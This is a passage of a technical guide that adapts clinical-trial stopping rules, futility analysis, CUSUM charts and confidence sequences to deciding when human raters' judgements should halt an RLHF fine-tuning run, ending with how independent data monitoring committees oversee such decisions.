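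The main reason to use a looser harm rule in fine-tuning is that a false halt does little damage. With a one-sided error of 5%, Pocock's five-look boundary drops from 2.41 to 2.12. The team would then halt after the first batch at a win rate of 42.7% instead of 41.7%, and its chance of detecting a true win rate of 40% at that point would rise from 69% to 79%. The 5% applies to one checkpoint, so the risk of a false halt is higher over a run with several checkpoints.

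The team can use a stricter rule for making a new checkpoint the reference than for halting. Changing the reference means claiming a benefit, and a mistake would distort every later comparison. A reasonable combination is a Pocock-type harm boundary at 5% and an O'Brien–Fleming-type benefit boundary at 2.5%.

### Futility and conditional power

A futility rule saves effort by stopping a comparison that is unlikely to reach its goal. Suppose a team wants to show that a checkpoint is better than the reference and plans 1,050 judgements to detect a 55% win rate. After 525 judgements, the win rate is 51.1%. This doesn't suggest harm, but the team may doubt that the remaining 525 judgements are worth buying.

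Conditional power is the chance of a significant result at the end, given the results so far. The final value of B is its current value plus whatever the remaining judgements add. That addition has a mean of θ(1 − t) and a variance of 1 − t. The result is significant if the total exceeds a critical value z, so the probability is

conditional power = Φ((B + θ(1 − t) − z)/√(1 − t))

In the example, t = 0.5, Z = 0.5 and z = 1.96, so B is 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.354. If the current trend continues, θ is B/t, or 0.707, and the remaining judgements should add another 0.354. The formula gives Φ((0.707 − 1.96)/0.707) = Φ(−1.77), or about 4%.

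The answer depends heavily on what the team assumes about the judgements it has not yet collected:

| Assumed win rate in the second half | θ | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no improvement) | 0 | 1% |
| 51.1% (current trend) | 0.71 | 4% |
| 55% (the improvement planned for) | 3.24 | 51% |

The last figure makes sense because the checkpoint needs a win rate of almost exactly 55% in the second half to reach significance. If 55% is its true win rate, it has about an even chance of doing so.

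Trials commonly consider stopping when conditional power is below 10% or 20%. SISCER treats the originally planned effect as the usual assumption, while *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety* calls the current trend more realistic. The next table shows the trade-off for a single futility check halfway through, with a 20% threshold.

| Assumption about the second half | Chance of stopping if the checkpoint is no better | Chance of stopping if its true win rate is 55% |
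|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 83% | 9% |
| Win rate of 55% | 36% | 0.4% |

The team would stop at any win rate below 52.1% if it projected from the current trend, but only below 49.2% if it assumed a win rate of 55%. The first rule saves far more judgements on checkpoints that have not improved, but it abandons about one in 11 that have. That may be acceptable if another checkpoint will be ready tomorrow. If the team has a single candidate for release, it should probably use the second rule.

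Lan and colleagues proved that the patient rule also limits the chance of missing a real effect. If that chance is β without the rule, and the trial stops whenever conditional power under the planned effect is γ or less, the chance rises to at most β/(1 − γ). With β = 10% and γ = 20%, the limit is 12.5%, even if the team checks after every judgement.

Conditional power is not very informative early in a trial. In one of SISCER's examples, a trial designed with 80% power still had a conditional power of 79% after 15% of the expected deaths, despite a fairly weak result. A team gains little by checking for futility before it has collected a quarter of its planned judgements.

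A futility rule is also a poor substitute for a harm rule. When CAST crossed its harm boundary, its conditional power was still 33%, assuming that the trial reached the 425 events first planned and that the drugs reduced sudden deaths and cardiac arrests by a quarter, as the investigators had hoped. A futility rule with a 20% threshold would have let the trial continue. With the 300 events that the board had come to expect, conditional power falls to 10%.

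The boundary's shape can matter for futility as well as for harm. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, using the hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients in the two groups relapse or die (1 means no difference). At the second interim look of an O'Brien–Fleming-type design, the ratio was 0.87, below the futility limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued. A Pocock-type design needed more patients, and at its second look the ratio was 0.88, above the limit of 0.85, so the trial would have stopped.

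Some teams should do without a futility rule. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, in *Decisions About Early Termination*, point out that doctors who already use a treatment may not accept a negative result from a small trial. SISCER describes a set of trials of testosterone in older men that had no futility plan, partly because the investigators wanted full safety data. A fine-tuning team may likewise want all 1,050 judgements if it is also using them to measure harms.

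### Binding and non-binding futility rules

Adding a futility rule makes false claims of benefit rarer, because it stops some checkpoints that would later have crossed the benefit boundary by luck. A team can therefore lower the benefit boundary slightly and still keep the chance of a false claim at 2.5%. The futility rule is then binding, meaning the team must stop when the results cross it. If the team continues anyway, the checkpoint gets extra chances to cross the lowered boundary, and false claims become more common than planned. Perini and colleagues warn about this in online experiments.

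With a non-binding rule, the team calculates the benefit boundary as if the futility rule did not exist. This makes the benefit boundary slightly higher, but the team can then overrule the futility rule without raising the risk of a false claim. SISCER recommends this approach because boards sometimes ignore futility boundaries.

Ciolino and colleagues describe the non-binding futility rule used in the SHINE trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke. The investigators planned for 1,400 patients and four interim looks. They would consider stopping if the p-value was at least 0.949 at the first look, 0.896 at the second, 0.652 at the third and 0.293 at the fourth. The high early thresholds made it hard to stop early. The trial stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled. About 20.5% of patients had good outcomes with intensive control and 21.6% with standard control.

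The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 shows why a team might want room to overrule a futility rule. SISCER reports that the trial stopped for futility when conditional power was about 10%, but the final analysis found a significant benefit. The interim look used the investigators' assessments of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central panel's assessments and included more follow-up data. A fine-tuning team could make the same mistake by using general raters for a futility check and experts for the final decision.

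If the team continues past a futility boundary, it should write down why and recalculate its chance of success, as *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety* recommends. Otherwise, a team attached to a checkpoint can keep collecting judgements without admitting that the odds are poor.

### Rating one checkpoint in batches

All these rules assume that each new batch measures the same quantity as the last. When raters compare two frozen checkpoints, the true win rate stays the same across batches, provided the prompts and raters come from the same mix. A model that keeps training between looks does not meet this assumption.

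The order in which ratings come back can still bias an interim analysis. Tsiatis and Davidian (2022), in *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials*, give an example from a Covid-19 trial that followed patients for 90 days. The investigators learned of a death at once but had to wait the full 90 days to classify a survivor, so an analysis of all the results available midway would have overstated the death rate. Similarly, raters finish short answers before long ones, so an early look at the available ratings will miss a decline that is mainly in long answers. The team should assign prompts to batches at random and wait for all of a batch's ratings before analyzing them.

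In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock-type error spending to automatic tests of AI models, using stored results for 206 models that answer questions about images. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the test questions. They also compared 1,000 pairs of leading models, checking for a significant difference after every 100 questions. When two models were more than 2 points apart, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole test, so early stopping may save little when neighbouring checkpoints have similarly close scores.

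Their method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. But it could use up to 14,400 questions on a difficult pair, so this does not show that sequential testing is more sensitive. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed test is slightly more powerful for the same number of questions. The advantage of their method is that it uses more questions on the pairs that are harder to separate. They suggest using it for human annotation too, but did not test that.

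Perini and colleagues' experiments resemble human ratings more closely because their data came from real users over several days. Their design stops an experiment when a positive final result has become either very likely or very unlikely. On about 2,000 online experiments at Meta, it cut the average length from 14 days to 8.0, a reduction of 43.1%. In simulations it cut the average by 41.7%, to 8.2 days, compared with 9.0 for O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and 9.4 for Pocock's. An experiment that never crossed a boundary ran for 17 days instead of 14. When the researchers held the maximum at 14 days, the simulated reduction fell to 34.5%.

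They also had to correct for the same users appearing day after day, which made results from different days correlated. A team has the same problem if the same raters work on every batch. With five batches and a correlation of 0.1 between any two, the design effect is 1.4, so the five batches provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. Boundaries that ignored this would cause too many false halts.

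Early stopping also distorts the estimated win rate, so the team can trust the decision to halt more than the estimated size of the decline. For example, a checkpoint with a true win rate of 45% can cross Pocock's boundary in the first batch only if its observed win rate is 41.7% or lower, so any halt at that point makes the decline look worse than it is.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

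Bayesian statistics offers another way to stop early. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing any data, and updates it as results arrive. Pilditch (2026) used this approach at the UK AI Security Institute in *Knowing When to Stop*. Testing stops once there is a 97% chance that the model's score lies within a range less than 5 points wide, or once more testing barely narrows that range. For models that score below 1%, testing continues much longer, because a rare success may be the most important thing to find.

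In nine settings, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The shortened runs' scores differed from the full runs' by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reductions depend on the generous starting plan of ten attempts per question. They were largest for graded scores and smaller for right-or-wrong answers, which carry less information. A team might therefore learn more from each judgement by asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer.

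A precision rule is less useful for deciding whether to halt. With win-or-loss judgements and a win rate near 50%, narrowing the 97% interval to 5 points takes about 1,900 judgements, far more than the 1,050 needed to detect a 45% win rate. Even if the new checkpoint were losing 60% of its comparisons, the precision rule would need about 1,800 judgements, whereas a harm rule would usually have halted after one or two batches.

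Bayesian methods have an advantage that Pilditch calls the stopping rule principle. The updated probabilities depend only on the prior and the data, so they mean the same thing whether the analyst looked once or 50 times. But this does not control how often a healthy checkpoint triggers a halt. Pilditch says the method guarantees a narrow range but not an error rate. In one simulation, ranges meant to contain the true score 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The method also assumes that the model does not change during testing.

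A team might halt fine-tuning whenever the probability of a decline passes 97.5%. With a flat prior, which treats all win rates as equally plausible, this is the same as halting when Z falls below −1.96. Five looks would then produce false halts about 7% of the time, the same rate as repeated testing without any correction.

A sceptical prior reduces the risk of a false halt. Suppose the team uses a prior that carries as much weight as 210 judgements split evenly between the checkpoints. The value of Z needed to halt then falls from 2.77 after the first batch to 2.40 after the second and 2.15 after the fifth. The risk of a false halt stays below 5%, because every limit is stricter than Pocock's limit of 2.12, which gives a risk of exactly 5%. A team that prefers Bayesian rules can estimate this risk before the run by simulating a few thousand healthy checkpoints and counting how many the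 rule would stop.

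## Adjusting the rules for a model that changes between looks

Trial boundaries assume one fixed effect, but each look during a training run tests a different checkpoint. The boundaries can therefore mislead a team that combines judgements from several looks.

### How pooled judgements hide a recent fall

Suppose a team takes five looks at a model that improves and then gets worse. The team collects 400 new judgements at each look and uses the same reference checkpoint throughout. For simplicity, the observed win rates in the table equal the true ones.

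| Look | Win rate of the current checkpoint | Z from new judgements | Pooled win rate | Z from all judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 1.6 | 54.0% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 57% | 2.8 | 55.5% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 56% | 2.4 | 55.7% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.0 | 54.3% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 44% | −2.4 | 52.2% | 2.0 |

At the fifth look, raters clearly prefer the reference to the current checkpoint, but the pooled result still favours the model in training. If the win rate stayed at 44%, the pooled Z would not fall below even an uncorrected limit of −1.96 until the tenth look.

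The pooled boundary still controls an error rate, but one that concerns the average checkpoint. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) proved in *Confidence Horizons* that boundaries like Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's remain valid in large samples when the mean changes from one observation to the next, as long as the analyst is estimating the running average. A pooled harm rule set at 2.5% therefore limits the chance of halting when the average win rate of all checkpoints so far is 50% or more. The team wants to know the latest checkpoint's win rate, which may be higher or lower than that average. If a run starts badly and recovers, the early losses can halt it even though the current checkpoint is already better than the reference.

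In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in trials where a treatment harms only some patients. They simulated a trial of 2,000 people with one check halfway through, using O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. When the treatment harmed 10% of participants and had no effect on the rest, the trial stopped less than 20% of the time, even if the harm was as large as one standard deviation of the outcome. Their remedy estimates how likely each participant is to belong to a harmed group and gives the likelier ones more weight in the test.

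A fine-tuning team has an easier task because it knows which checkpoint wrote each answer, but it must decide beforehand to test the latest checkpoint. If it picks the past look with the worst result and tests the same judgements, it will often mistake bad luck for a decline. Adam and colleagues avoid a similar error by leaving out each participant's own outcome when estimating that participant's weight.

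### Fresh judgements at every look

The simplest fix is to test only the judgements of the current checkpoint and divide the permitted risk of a false halt among the looks. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false halt is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Testing at the 1% level reduces that chance to 4.9%, and the team then halts when Z falls below −2.33 instead of −1.64.

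This rule makes no assumption about how the model changes between looks. If no checkpoint is worse than the reference, and the prompts and raters at each look are a fair sample, the chance of a false halt over the whole run is at most 5%. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) explains that the looks need not be independent, because the chance that at least one test gives a false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances.

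The shares need not be equal. If the team does not know how long training will last, it can spend a fixed fraction of the remaining risk at each look, which Bax and colleagues call geometric spending. Starting with 5% and spending a fifth of the remainder each time gives 1% at the first look, 0.8% at the second and 0.64% at the third. By the tenth look the share is 0.13%, and the team needs a Z of −3.0 or lower to halt.

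At the stricter 1% limit, detecting a 45% win rate nine times out of ten requires about 1,300 judgements per look, compared with 860 at 5%. Within a look, the team can still collect judgements in batches and use one of the trial boundaries, with its total error set to 1%. Looks with fewer judgements can work if the decline lasts. With 500 judgements per look, the rule has a 46% chance of detecting a 45% win rate at the first look after the fall, 71% by the second and 85% by the third.

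Some teams may have the reference checkpoint answer a fixed set of prompts once, then reuse those answers at every look. The looks then share part of their measurement error. If the reference happened to produce unusually good answers, every later checkpoint appears worse than it is. If the results of any two looks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false halt over five looks is about 4.0%, compared with 4.9% for independent looks, so dividing the allowed false-halt rate among the looks is still safe. But after one false alarm, the chance that another given look also produces one is about 13% instead of 1%, so a second alarm based on the same reference answers only weakly confirms the first.

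For a harm rule, it is better to use new prompts and new reference answers at each look, and generating them takes very few resources. Using the same reference answers at every look would make it easier to compare one look with another, because the common error cancels.

### Adding up small falls with a CUSUM chart

Testing each look separately wastes some evidence. Three mildly bad results in a row suggest a decline even if none of them crosses the limit. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up such results without letting early successes hide them. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. To watch for a falling win rate, the team updates a running total S after each batch of judgements:

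S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} − Z_t − c)

Z_t comes only from batch t. The total starts at zero, and the team halts fine-tuning when the total reaches a limit h. The allowance c stops ordinary noise from building up. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets c at half the shift to be detected quickly, measured in standard deviations. With 100 judgements per batch, a win rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a fall to 45% is a shift of one standard error and c is 0.5.

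Here is a run with a limit of h = 4:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 54% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 47% | 43% | 45% | 42% | 41% | 44% |
| Z | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The chart halts the run at batch 10, although no single batch has a Z below −1.96 and the pooled win rate of 48.1% has a Z of only −1.2. It detects the decline because S cannot go below zero, so the four good batches do not offset later losses. S was last at zero after batch 4, which suggests the decline began then. The average win rate since then is 43.7%, which probably exaggerates the fall a little, as estimates made at an early stop usually do.

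Statisticians judge a CUSUM by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. The next table gives the average number of batches before an alarm, using the textbook's figures for charts that detect changes in both directions, with h = 5. It expresses the textbook's shifts as win rates for batches of 100.

| True win rate | Each batch tested alone (limits of ±3) | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
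|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 47.5% | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 45% | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 35% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects small, lasting falls much faster and sudden large ones slightly more slowly, so people often run both charts together, according to the textbook. In the last column, S starts at h/2 instead of zero. Lucas and Crosier suggested this for restarting a process after a repair that may not have worked, and a team could use it after a rollback.

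The textbook also describes a moving average that gives the latest batch a weight of 20% and shrinks every older weight by a fifth with each new batch. Its detection times are almost the same as the CUSUM's, so it is another reasonable way to weight old judgements.

Average time to a false alarm suits factories, which run for years, but a training team wants to know the chance of a false halt before the run ends. That chance is at most the number of batches in the run divided by the average time to a false alarm, measured in batches. With h = 5, a chart that detects only falls averages about 930 batches between false alarms, so a run of 25 batches has at most a 2.7% chance of a false halt. Lowering h to 4 raises that limit to about 7.4% but cuts the average delay at a 45% win rate from about 10 batches to 8.

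The CUSUM does not save many ratings when detecting a fall of that size. Five looks of 500 judgements use the same 2,500 judgements as 25 batches of 100 and would detect a 45% win rate about as quickly. The CUSUM is more useful if the team is worried about smaller falls or can collect ratings steadily in small batches.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, summarise the classical result that if the distributions before and after a change are known, no other rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM. In fine-tuning, nobody knows the later win rate in advance, and it may decline gradually instead of dropping at once. The team can check how its chart would perform under a steady decline using the free software that Knoth (2024) documents in *Statistical Process Control*.

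### Rules that allow unplanned looks

In the methods so far, the team plans its looks or batches without regard to the results. If it wants to be able to order another 50 judgements because a result is close to the limit, it can use a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a series of intervals, updated after every observation, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds no matter when or why the team stops.

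The intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones because they must hold at so many possible stopping times. Howard and colleagues kept theirs less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals over a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes. If the intervals were twice as wide, a team would need four times as many judgements to match the precision of ordinary ones.

Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give a large-sample version that also allows the true mean to change over time. After t judgements, the interval is

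average so far ± √[ 2(tσ²ρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × log(√(tσ²ρ² + 1)/α) ]

For wins and losses near 50%, the standard deviation σ is about 0.5. The error rate α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence. The team chooses ρ beforehand to set the number of judgements at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. With ρ = 0.13, that number is about 2,000. The interval is then ±3.4 points, compared with ±2.2 for an ordinary interval with a single planned look. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many judgements.

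This interval allows for a changing mean, but it covers the average so far, so it does not solve the team's problem. In the five-look example, it would run from 48.8% to 55.6% at the last look, which is correct for the average of the five checkpoints, but the latest checkpoint has a win rate of 44%. A team using confidence sequences in a harm rule should start a new one for each checkpoint and divide the allowed error among them.

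Most teams also have a maximum budget, which makes the intervals narrower if it is known in advance. Mathis and Waudby-Smith's method allows a look after every judgement between a chosen start and end. From 210 to 1,050 judgements, its limit is about 2.7 standard errors, compared with 2.4 for Pocock's five looks and at least 3.0 for the sequence without an end. They found that checking after every judgement leads to stopping sooner on average, but a few planned looks are slightly more likely to detect a real difference.

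An e-process tracks evidence as a running value, like a bettor's bankroll. The value starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.1 each time the new checkpoint loses a comparison and by 0.9 each time it wins, and stays the same after a tie. If no checkpoint is worse than the reference, the expected value never rises above 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. A team that halts at 20 can therefore check after every judgement, even as the model changes, and have at most a 5% chance of a false halt.

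But early success weakens this method as much as it weakens pooling. In the five-look example, the value would be below one billionth after four looks. At a 44% win rate, it would then take about 3,500 judgements to reach 20, compared with about 430 from a fresh start.

Shin and colleagues solve this with e-detectors, which start a new e-process at every observation and combine them by taking either the largest value or the sum. The team halts when the combined value reaches 1/α, and the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. The observations need not be independent or identically distributed.

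Whenever the CUSUM's S is above zero, it is the logarithm of the largest value in one such e-detector. A limit of h = 5 therefore guarantees an average of at least e⁵, or 148, batches between false alarms. The figure of 930 applies if every batch is independent and has a true win rate of exactly 50%. To guarantee 930 without those assumptions, the team would have to raise h to 6.8, which would increase the average delay at a 45% win rate from about 10 batches to 14.

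Shin and colleagues also show how to limit the chance of any false alarm by giving the separate e-processes starting weights that add up to no more than 1. With 25 equally weighted batches and a 5% risk of a false alarm, h would be 6.2 and the average delay would be about 13 batches. In a run with no fixed end, the later weights have to shrink, so later declines take longer to detect.

For most teams, fresh judgements at a few planned looks will be enough. The guarantee is easy to understand, and raters work in batches anyway. A confidence sequence is worth the extra judgements it needs when the team expects to extend looks in response to the results.

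### Stopping after several declines in a row

A common shortcut is to stop when the score has fallen k times in a row. If quality is constant and the errors at different looks are independent, every ordering of k + 1 scores is equally likely. Only one ordering falls at every step, so the chance of k straight declines is 1/(k + 1)!, or 4.2% for k = 3. That figure covers a single window of four scores. Each later look adds another window, so the chance of a false stop over the whole run is higher.

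| Declines required | One window | Anywhere in 6 scores | Anywhere in 10 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 52% | 77% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 11% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 4.3% |

Collecting more judgements does not reduce these false halts. A larger sample makes the random falls smaller, but the rule counts a fall of a tenth of a point the same as a fall of ten points.

The rule can also miss a real decline, because one score that is high by chance resets the count. If the win rate falls by 2 points per look and each look has 400 judgements, any three successive scores have only a 46% chance of showing two declines.

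Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop, a scheduling rule that stops a run after two declines, and reported that it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. The rate was low because of the kinds of runs they simulated. Their simulator modelled 200 fine-tuning jobs on 64 GPUs, and 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the quality score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.1 to 0.3. In the other 40%, it rose steadily to the end apart from random noise. Each RLHF run was scored every 15% of training, or six times before the end. On a run with flat quality and independent noise, the same rule would stop 52% of the time. The simulation included no flat runs, although training often levels off. Halting on a plateau may do little harm if the model has finished improving, but the team would lose any gains that came later.

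Their tests with noisier scores are more relevant to human ratings. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.03 to 0.12, missed declines rose from 2.4% to 30.4% and false halts from 2.9% to 14.0%. A win rate based on 400 judgements has a standard deviation of only 0.025, but the team may be looking for a fall of 0.05, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in the tests. Relative to a fall of that size, the win rate would be almost as noisy as the scores in the noisiest test.

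About 96 of the simulated jobs were overoptimising. The rule stopped 127 jobs when it required one decline, 93 with two, 57 with three and 2 with four. The settings that require more declines fail mainly because the simulated peaks come so late that few scores remain. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about runs that peak in their first tenth, which are a real possibility given Sahoo and Shenk's results. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the errors in successive scores were independent, and they warn that correlated errors would probably cause more false halts. They say the main missing check is a test of the rule on records of real training runs.

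Bax and colleagues offer a sounder way to require repetition, which is to count the looks that give a statistically significant result, so a tiny fall doesn't count. If a halt requires two significant results out of five, each test can use the 2% level and the total risk of a false halt is still at most 5 × 2% / 2 = 5%, no matter how the looks are correlated. If the looks were independent, each test could use a level of about 7.6%.

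At that looser level and with 500 judgements per look, the team would have a 62% chance of detecting a lasting fall to 45% by the second look after the fall, and an 89% chance by the third. The single-result rule at 1% gives 71% and 85%. Requiring two results is slightly better in the long run, but it can never halt at the first look after a fall, so it cannot detect one that happens just before the last look.

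### Why forecasts from the current trend mislead

A futility rule based on conditional power requires an assumption about future judgements, usually that the win rate will stay constant. This is reasonable if those judgements are of the same checkpoint, but not if they are of checkpoints that do not exist yet.

In the five-look example, the pooled win rate after three looks is 55.7%. If that rate continued, there would be a better than 99.9% chance that the final pooled result would significantly favour the new model. The final result does so narrowly, with a Z of 1.97 against a threshold of 1.96, but the model at the end of the run is worse than the reference.

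The opposite mistake is to stop a run that would have improved. Suppose the win rates at five looks are 46%, 47%, 52%, 56% and 58%. After the second look, the current trend gives almost no chance of success, so a futility rule would stop the run, even though its last checkpoint would have been clearly better than the reference. A harm rule with fresh judgements and a 1% limit would have let it continue, since the first two Z values are only −1.6 and −1.2.

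Fitting a curve instead of a straight line doesn't help much, because early results contain little information about where the curve will peak. With α = 0.8, Gao and colleagues' formula peaks at a KL divergence of 28 if β is 0.3 and 403 if β is 0.2. But at a KL divergence of 2.25, the gains it predicts for these two values of β differ by only 6%. Human-judged win rates are rarely precise enough to distinguish such curves.

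A team can still use conditional power to decide whether to finish rating one checkpoint. For the run as a whole, it could instead set a deadline, for example by agreeing to review the project if no checkpoint has clearly beaten the reference by the fourth look. The team would have to decide how much training it is willing to pay for without a result, but it would not need to forecast how checkpoints that raters have not seen will perform.

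## Who may stop the run

When a result crosses a stopping boundary, the training lead can act fastest but may also be the person who most wants the run to continue. Clinical trials have the same conflict. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recommended that a formal committee review the accumulating data, because people closely involved in a trial may not judge its results objectively. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes how these committees have worked since then. That guidance was still in force in July 2026, because FDA had not finalised its 2024 draft replacement.

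### How a data monitoring committee works

The company or agency responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, usually appoints the data monitoring committee. Three members can be enough. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician who understands how to analyse data repeatedly as it accumulates. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist. Some committees include a person with the disease, or a close relative of one, who is not taking part in the trial.

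Many trials have no data monitoring committee. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, 29% of protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003 reported one. Short trials and trials with few known risks often don't need one. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold note in *How to Run DMC?* (2024) that the 2006 guidance advised against committees for most studies, while the 2024 draft describes more uses for them.

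Members should have no financial stake in the result, and FDA's 2024 draft extends this to financial ties with the sponsor's direct competitors. Investigators who enrol patients should not serve, because seeing an early trend might change whom they recruit. Someone with strong views about the treatment has an "intellectual" conflict of interest and is usually a poor choice too.

Excluding everyone with any connection to the sponsor would remove many of the best-informed experts. CTTI's *Recommendations* (2025), from a US partnership that works to improve clinical trials, therefore accepts minor ties if members disclose them, such as having served on a committee for a different product from the same sponsor several years earlier. Members report any new ties at each meeting and may have to resign. The sponsor still chooses and pays the members, so FDA treats independence as a matter of degree.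 In government-funded trials, the board often includes a non-voting representative of the sponsor, according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*.

Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor and the committee agree on a written charter. It specifies the meeting schedule, who may attend, who may see which data, how many members must be present, and what the committee may recommend. CTTI wants the charter to state whether the statistical rules are binding and how the sponsor and committee will settle disagreements. Writing the charter in advance makes it harder to change the procedure to suit the results.

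Meetings have separate sessions so that the committee can talk to the sponsor without revealing the results. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts, late data and findings from other trials. In the closed session, the members see the results for each treatment group, and the only other person present is the statistician who prepared them. If a sponsor insists on sending its own people to the closed session, FDA recommends that the committee be able to meet alone in an executive session. The committee's reports and minutes also have open and closed parts.

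One statistician prepares the results and a different one votes on the committee. Ideally, the one who prepares the results has no part in running the trial. The trial's main statistician knows the study best, but preparing the results could cause a problem if the trial's leaders later discussed changing its size or main outcome. That statistician might be the only person in the room who knew which change would favour the drug, and could reveal it even through a facial expression. FDA accepts that trials have mostly managed well with one person doing both jobs, since such changes are infrequent.

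After the closed session, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change, suspend or stop the trial. FDA's 2024 draft states that the sponsor makes the final decision. CTTI says the recommendation should go to leaders with the authority to act on it, not to the staff who run the trial. If the sponsor and the committee cannot agree, the sponsor prevails but should send regulators and ethics boards its reasons and the committee's written recommendation. Those bodies can then act on their own assessment.

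The committee's influence therefore depends partly on outsiders learning when the sponsor overrules it. A similar committee for fine-tuning would lack this source of influence if the company had no outsider to inform. The company could partly make up for this by sending every overruled recommendation to its board of directors.

### When to depart from a boundary

FDA expects a committee to usually recommend stopping when the results cross a boundary, but says the committee is "not obligated to do so". For example, a drug may cross its boundary for benefit just as a safety problem emerges, and the committee may need more data to tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks. To judge this, the members need to know which group is taking the drug. The CAST board chose not to know at first, but FDA advises against this because evidence that would justify stopping for harm might be too weak to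 justify stopping for benefit.

A committee that stops a trial for benefit before the results reach the boundary loses control of the false-positive rate, but continuing after a crossing does not raise that rate. With a harm rule in fine-tuning, halting without a crossing adds false halts, and continuing after a crossing adds missed declines. In most runs a pause does much less harm than a missed decline, so a sensible plan lets many people pause the run on judgement alone but makes it hard to continue past a boundary.

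The best reason to overrule a crossing is a fault in the measurement. Software may have swapped the two checkpoints' labels, or a batch may have gone to raters with the wrong instructions. Somebody can check the records for either error, and the CAST board made similar checks before it stopped two of the drugs. A claim that the raters penalised something unimportant is a much weaker reason, because the team had the chance to define quality before the run.

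Judgement also matters because nobody can list every possible harm beforehand. The FDA wants committees to see summaries of adverse events in each group, including unexpected kinds. It also warns that comparing many kinds of events will produce some differences by chance. In a fine-tuning run, the person monitoring the ratings can read a random sample of answers at each look. If the new checkpoint seems to have started flattering users, the next step is to measure flattery on new prompts.

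### Keeping the ratings from the training team

Trial staff who know the interim results may recruit or treat patients differently. A sponsor that knows them also loses the freedom to make legitimate changes. If another study reveals a better way to measure recovery, the sponsor can adopt it without suspicion only if it has not seen its own interim results. Otherwise, it cannot show that it did not choose the new measure because its drug was ahead on it.

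A committee can monitor results while revealing very little about them. In the trial described in *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, two clinicians and an independent statistician review the data after 40, 100 and 200 patients. They tell the steering committee, which oversees the trial, only whether they recommend continuing.

In fine-tuning, the main danger is that the team will tune the model to the ratings. The team might change the reward, the mix of training prompts or the size of each training step, check the human ratings, and keep the changes that raised them. The ratings are then part of the training process, even though people select the changes instead of an algorithm. After enough rounds, the ratings become a second proxy reward, and a high win rate is no longer independent evidence of quality.

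A harm rule becomes much less reliable if the team can see the results and continue with whichever version passes. Suppose the rule uses 1,050 judgements and detects a 45% win rate nine times out of ten. The team's checkpoint fails, so the team trains three modified versions, all of which also have a true win rate of 45%. If raters judge each version separately, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten versions it is 65%.

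Using new prompts at every look does not solve this problem, because the raters' general tastes stay the same. New prompts stop the team from tuning the model to particular questions, but if the raters like long, confident answers, the team can still gradually learn to produce them.

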